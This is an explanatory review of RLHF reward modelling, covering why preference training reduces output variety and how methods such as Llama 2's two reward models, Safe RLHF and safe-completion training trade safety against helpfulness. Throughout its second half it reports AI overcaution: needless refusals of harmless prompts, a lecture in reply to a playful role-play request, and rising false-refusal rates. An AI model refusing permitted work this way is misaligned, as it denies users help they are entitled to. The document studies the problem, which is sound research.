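Most reward models give each answer one score, even when the annotators wanted different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained with the standard loss ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average probability of beating each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all possible answers, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

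Suppose 60% of annotators rank answer A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A. The table shows how often each answer beats the others.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most annotators rank A first, but B gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to C, while 40% rank A last. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these percentages puts B about 0.31 points above A. If the reference model gives the three answers equally often, the trained policy gives B 51% of the time with β at 1 and more than 95% of the time with β at 0.1.

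Suppose people rank three stories. Story A is vivid, but 40% of people put it last, while story B is competent and nobody minds it. Training on these preferences results in a blander model, even though none of the three stories may break any rules. The 40% who put A last could simply have a different sense of humour.

A simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how much a reward model can underrate options that divide opinion. Each option had a value between 0 and 1. Everyone agreed about options below 0.8. For options above that, half of the judges saw twice the value and half saw none, which left the average unchanged. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which ranks a divisive option with an average value of 1 level with an uncontroversial one worth only 0.45. A comparison records which answer someone preferred but not how strongly, so the enthusiasm of half the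 judges can't make up for the rejection by the other half.

Borda counts don't always favour the bland answer, though. If A were the dull story and B the vivid one, the vivid story would win with the same votes. The winner also depends on which answers the developer includes. Without C, A would beat B by 60% to 40%. The explanation therefore works only if distinctive answers divide people more than ordinary ones do.

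That seems plausible, and PRISM's annotators did give lower ratings to answers with definite opinions. Jiang and colleagues also found that 25 people judging the same pair of open-ended answers often disagreed, but they did not test whether the more original answers caused the most disagreement.

### Explanation 4: concentration on high scores

Training can also narrow a policy without any shared taste or disagreement among annotators. When β is low, the formula for the best policy turns small differences in score into large differences in frequency. Suppose two stories are equally good, but the reward model scores one 0.3 points higher by chance. With β at 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, training multiplies that story's odds relative to the other by about 400.

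According to the summary *KL Regularized RL is designed to mode collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues argue that models lose variety because the usual training objective favours that result, not because the optimiser fails. Neither the reward term nor the KL term directly encourages several different good answers. Limited sampling reduces variety further, as it did when Zhu and colleagues trained only on correct solutions.

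Reward models seem to make arbitrary distinctions between good answers. Jiang and colleagues found that reward scores correlated less strongly with average human ratings among answers of similar quality. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because a correlation usually shrinks when the ratings hardly differ. Still, any difference in reward between equally good answers trains the policy to favour the higher-scoring one.

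The RL-Zero results show that reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow a model this much. Those models' training didn't reward good creative writing, so it did little to favour one story over another. The narrowing requires both an algorithm that concentrates on high-scoring answers and a reward that scores some answers higher than others.

If annotators' taste for familiar text were the main cause, models from different developers should give the same answers, because their base models learned from similar text. The river metaphor fits this prediction. If random scoring errors were the main cause, each model should overuse different answers, as the names Elara and Elias suggest. Shared training data alone could also make models give the same answers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

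### An experiment that would separate them

Only the first explanation needs penalties for violations, since the other three would also work with a reward made up entirely of bonuses. To measure how much each contributes, researchers could train one model several times with the same story prompts, algorithm and β. The first run would use an ordinary reward model trained on everyone's labels, and each later run would change one thing about the reward.

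| Explanation | Change to the reward | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties | People find faultless stories that the reward model marked as faulty, and correct the scores | Variety recovers |
| Typical text | Both stories in each training pair are equally probable under the base model | Variety recovers, and the favourites are less conventional |
| Averaging | Annotators with similar tastes get their own reward model, with as many labels as before | Each group's policy favours stories that the pooled policy rarely writes |
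| Concentration | Each story gets a fixed random score, with the same spread as before | Variety falls about as much as in the first run |

The starting model should be trained on stories written by people, so that it doesn't reproduce another model's patterns. The researchers would need to measure variety only among stories without violations, because otherwise removing bad stories would look like a loss of variety. They would also need stories that people wrote for the same prompts, to show how much variety to expect.

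The run with random scores matters most for interpreting the others because it would show how much the algorithm narrows the model's answers when score differences are meaningless. Only narrowing beyond that amount would be evidence about what annotators reward or penalise.

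## Training that scores safety and helpfulness separately

Developers can score safety and helpfulness separately and choose how to combine the scores, instead of training one reward model to weigh one against the other. If over-refusal comes from mixing penalties with helpfulness, separating them should reduce it. Experiments since 2023 only partially support this idea. Separate scores make the balance easier to control, but needless refusals seem to depend more on whether training rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous.

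Most of these methods combine the two scores into a single number and train the policy on that number. Training would be the same if one reward model had produced it. Separate scoring can therefore help only if it makes the scores more accurate or lets developers adjust the balance between them.

### Llama 2's two reward models

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Meta thought that having to distinguish dangerous requests from ordinary ones, as well as good answers from bad ones, might confuse a single model. Helpfulness comparisons still made up a tenth of the safety model's training data, and including them made the model more accurate on pairs in which both answers were safe.

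Even so, the safety model was right on 94.3% of pairs in which only the preferred answer was safe, but on 56.9% of pairs with two safe answers. The labellers were choosing the safer answer, and two safe answers may have given them little to choose between. That could explain the gap, though it also looks like the fault detection that critics of RLHF describe. The helpfulness model shows a similar pattern on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. It was right on 80.7% of pairs when labellers called the preferred answer significantly better, and on 54.7% when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure.

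During reinforcement learning, Meta combined the models with a rule:

reward = safety score, if the prompt has a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15;
reward = helpfulness score, otherwise.

The rule ignores the helpfulness score on any tagged prompt, even a harmless one tagged by mistake. On other prompts, it uses the safety score only if that score falls below the 0.15 threshold. In Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, and the threshold caught 55% of all unsafe answers. On ordinary prompts, where unsafe answers are rarer, false alarms probably make up a larger share of the answers below the threshold.

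One of Meta's examples shows how much the tag matters. A user asks the model to play a woman who considers pineapple on pizza an abomination, and invites her out for a slice. One version of the model accepted in character, and its response scored 0.58 for safety and 0.84 for helpfulness. Another declined and lectured the user about respectful language, which scored 0.70 for safety and 0.04 for helpfulness. The rule ranks the refusal higher if the prompt has a safety tag, but ranks the acceptance much higher if it doesn't.

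The lecture came from an experiment in which Meta held the number of helpfulness examples at about 900,000 and raised the number of safety examples from zero to about 100,000. The average helpfulness score stayed constant. But on 210 harmless prompts written to look risky, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe, the false refusal rate rose from 15% to 27%. On ordinary prompts it rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight.

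Using two reward models evidently did not prevent over-refusal, but the experiment was a weak test of them. Meta presents it as part of RLHF, yet it followed the recipe for supervised fine-tuning, so the reward rule may have played no part. The helpfulness model scored the lecture at 0.04, which also suggests that this model did not cause the policy to refuse.

### Safe RLHF and its adjustable penalty

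In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) treated safety as a limit the policy must respect while being as helpful as possible. Their annotators labelled each answer safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. They then compared each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a complete answer can win on helpfulness and a refusal on harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model R on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model C on the harmlessness comparisons.

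The cost model also learned from the safe and unsafe labels, which pushed the cost of unsafe answers above zero and that of safe answers below it. Cost therefore has a meaningful zero point, unlike an ordinary reward score, and this makes it possible to set a limit. Training seeks to

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where d controls how strict the limit is. To solve this, the researchers turned the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

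minimise over the policy, and maximise over λ ≥ 0: −E[R(x, y)] + λ(E[C(x, y)] + d).

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating λ. If the average cost exceeds the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more. Once the policy meets the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more again.

Adjusting λ matters for over-refusal because the penalty favours more cautious answers even when all the answers are safe. Each answer's total score is R − λC. Suppose a detailed, harmless answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1, while a refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −4. With λ at 2, the refusal scores 7 and the answer scores 4, but lowering λ to 0.5 puts the answer ahead, at 2.5 to 1. If λ were fixed at 2, training would keep favouring the refusal long after the policy had become safe.

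With a limit on the average cost, very safe answers can also offset dangerous ones. For example, nine refusals with a cost of −4 each and one dangerous answer with a cost of 10 average −2.6, which meets a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several successors to Safe RLHF, including one that replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee.

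Dai, Pan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds. From the second round on, they added prompts from researchers who tried to provoke unsafe answers. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to beating the original model about 89% and 80% of the time.

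The researchers also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved either safety or helpfulness but worsened the other, and even moderate ones did worse than the adjustable weight. In the idealised problem, a fixed weight equal to the adjustable weight's final value leads to the same best policy. The advantage therefore probably comes from finding a suitable weight and changing it during training.

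To test the effect of the labels, the researchers also had annotators give one overall preference for the first round's answers, then ran ordinary RLHF on those preferences. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. If labels that combine the two mainly taught caution, the opposite should have happened.

Annotators agreed more often when asked separately about helpfulness (69.0% of comparisons) and safety (66.5%) than when asked for an overall preference (61.7%). The slightly higher agreement on helpfulness than on safety counts against the premise that people agree mainly about faults. The main results don't include a refusal rate for harmless requests, so they don't show whether Safe RLHF reduces over-refusal.

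### Judging the answer instead of the request

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI adopted for GPT-5. OpenAI had trained earlier models, including o3, to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. This approach works when the user's intent is obvious. But many requests in biology or computer security have both legitimate and harmful uses, and a model trained this way can only answer them in full or refuse.

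Safe-completion training starts with examples for the model to imitate. Depending on the request, they give a full answer, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline with reasons and alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one reward model then scores the safety of the final answer, s, and another scores its helpfulness, h. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

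reward = h × s.

An answer with a serious violation gets a safety score of 0 and no reward, however helpful it is, while an answer with a minor violation keeps part of its reward. Among fully safe answers, the reward depends only on helpfulness. Under a penalty-only reward, by contrast, a refusal scores as well as any other faultless answer. An answer can score as helpful by doing what the user asked or by helping indirectly, for example by suggesting a safe alternative.

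Yuan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a request for the electrical specifications needed to remotely ignite a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks. The user might be preparing a display or building a weapon. o3 treated the request as a technical calculation and answered in full, but it refused when the researchers asked for the same information more bluntly. GPT-5 declined to give figures, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

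The table gives simplified, invented scores for the two schemes.

| Answer | Refusal training, if the request seems harmless | Refusal training, if it seems harmful | Safe completion (h × s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1 | 0 | 1.0 × 0 = 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| No figures, but standards and related help | 0 | 1 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |

A small change in how the request sounds reverses the ranking under refusal training. It doesn't under safe completion, because the answer contains the dangerous detail either way.

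The product still depends on an accurate safety score. If the safety model treated the full specifications as a minor violation and scored them 0.7, they would receive 0.7 overall and beat the safe alternative. Scoring harmless answers too low on safety can make answers bland. If a detailed answer to a harmless question received a safety score of 0.5, a vague answer with a helpfulness score of 0.6 would beat it. Credit for indirect help could also encourage needless refusals, unless the helpfulness model scores a safe direct answer above a well-written refusal.

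### Safe completion compared with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared GPT-5 with o3, which differ in many other ways. An AI judge scored answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, rating helpfulness from 1 to 4.

| Type of request | Safety, matched models | Helpfulness of safe answers, matched models | Safety, GPT-5 compared with o3 |
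|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | About the same | Small gain | Higher |
| Ambiguous | Higher | Small gain | 9 percentage points higher |
| Harmful | About the same | Gain of more than 1 point | 10 percentage points higher |

Safe completion raised helpfulness scores only slightly on harmless requests, where over-refusal occurs. Scores rose much more on harmful requests, partly because the scale gives a flat refusal 1 point, safety advice 2 and a concrete alternative 3. Safe completion therefore made justified refusals more useful, but there is less evidence that it made needless refusals rarer.

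The helpfulness averages also leave out unsafe answers. A refusal-trained model that answered half of the ambiguous requests in dangerous detail and refused the rest would be scored only on its refusals. Human reviewers gave a fairer comparison because they chose between complete pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They found the safe-completion version of the smaller model more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's.

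The safe-completion models' unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the smaller safe-completion model was slightly less safe than its refusal-trained counterpart on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour.

These results don't isolate the effect of multiplying the two scores. The safe-completion version was also trained on different examples, which included general guidance as a third option besides complying and refusing. OpenAI had also loosened its policy on illicit behaviour, so that an answer counted as unsafe only if it would materially help someone do harm, and a looser policy can reduce refusals under any reward.

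An outside test found that GPT-5.4, a later model, still did poorly on ambiguous requests. For *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks, along with four rewordings of each ambiguous version. They scored 20 models on helpfulness, counting unsafe answers as zero. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 0.56 out of 1. Harmless requests were rarely the main difficulty. When GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe answer to an ambiguous request, it often identified the request as needing caution in a separate test.

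Averaged across the models, 58% of vague answers that stayed on the risky topic were unsafe, compared with 19% of concrete answers to a safer version of the task. A vague answer can still reveal a weak point or a useful strategy. A model may therefore be able to avoid both vagueness and harm by answering a safer version of the task instead of removing detail.

Small changes in wording also affected whether the models answered safely. They gave safe answers to all five wordings of an ambiguous request in only 53% of cases, and switched between safe and unsafe answers in 25%. Uppaal and colleagues used an AI judge to score harm from 0 to 3. Its scores for ambiguous requests differed from human scores by 0.78 points on average, while human raters differed from one another by 0.56.

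### Direct rewards for answering

Newer safety training can still cause severe over-refusal. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety methods designed for reasoning models. The base model refused 1.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while the versions trained with the two methods refused 41.2% and 36.4%. When harmful requests were scattered in fragments through a long text, the trained versions still gave unsafe answers in 18% and 45% of cases.

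Several methods from 2026 counter this by making refusals of harmless requests lose points. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses Qwen3Guard, the classifier from the guard-only experiment in which almost every answer became a refusal. A safe response to a harmful prompt earns 1.5 points. On a sensitive but permissible prompt, a safe response earns 0.5 points, and answering earns another 1.0. A refusal of such a prompt therefore earns a third of the available points, whereas the guard-only reward gave it full marks.

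A yes-or-no reward for answering can't distinguish a thorough answer from a thin one. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) scores responses to harmless prompts on a scale from 0 for a full refusal to 1 for a fully helpful response. Partial refusals get intermediate scores, but the scale still measures how much a response refuses, so a dull answer that withholds nothing could score 1.

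*SAVeR²* (2026) adds separate rewards for usefulness, consistency and a lack of malicious content to its basic safety reward. Equal weights worked best, while giving one reward four times the weight of the others made training unstable. However, the two benchmarks used to choose the weights measure resistance to attacks, so equal weights may not be best for reducing refusals.

### Matched harmless examples

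A developer can also change the training examples by pairing each dangerous prompt with a harmless one that has similar wording, so the model can't do well by reacting to a word such as "kill". *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts expressions from harmful training prompts that a model may learn to associate with refusing, then generates harmless prompts containing them. For example, "inject", "drop" and "execute" can signal an attack but are also ordinary database terms.

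When the researchers paired the harmful examples with general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, the models still refused many harmless requests. Harmless examples matched to the harmful ones led to far fewer of these refusals, even when the researchers used fewer examples. They also made Llama 2 safer against harmful prompts. The type of harmless example therefore matters more than the number, at least in supervised training.

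*Discern Truth from Falsehood* traces over-refusal to the base model, which represents dangerous prompts and harmless prompts that look dangerous in similar ways. Its method, contrastive refinement, trains the model to represent them differently before safety training. This reduced over-refusal while preserving safety, but the tests covered only fairly small models.

Gains from training on lookalike prompts can be hard to interpret. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* trained its method for reducing over-refusal on 500 prompts, 100 of which came from over-refusal benchmarks, including XSTest and OR-Bench. It tested the method on other prompts from the same benchmarks, so part of any improvement may come from familiarity with their style. It also used two unrelated over-refusal tests and retrained several competing methods on the same kind of data, which makes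 the comparison fairer.

### Which change reduces refusals?

An experiment that isolates the effect of separate scoring would keep the labels and examples fixed. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* reports an experiment close to this, although it separates the reasoning from the final answer instead of safety from helpfulness. Three versions of a small model were trained with the same data and reward models. The first was rewarded only for its final answer and scored 0.892 on a combined measure of safety and compliance. The second was also rewarded for considering harmful interpretations, with the total reward applied to the whole response, and scored 0.910. The third was rewarded separately for its reasoning and its answer, and scored 0.930.

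These gains are small, and the combined measure can improve even when the model refuses more harmless prompts. It is a quadratic mean (the square root of the average of the two squared rates), which favours uneven results. A model that resists every attack but answers only 80% of harmless prompts scores 0.906, higher than the 0.900 for a model that achieves 90% on both.

Better supervision can make a larger difference without changing the reward's structure. The developers of the language model Beam enlarged the teacher model used in safety training from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters and kept the data and method fixed. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), over-refusal fell by 48.7% relative to its earlier rate. The pass rate on harmful requests also fell by 3.1%, so the model may have become somewhat more likely to answer requests in general.

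Changing the training examples can also reduce needless refusals without separate scores. The reward models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data favoured needless refusals far less often than those trained on harmlessness data alone. OpenAI's model also refused far fewer harmless requests after the company added needless refusals, labelled as bad answers, to its human safety data. In both cases one network still learned from safety and helpfulness comparisons together, so mixing the two goals can't have been the main cause of the refusals that disappeared.
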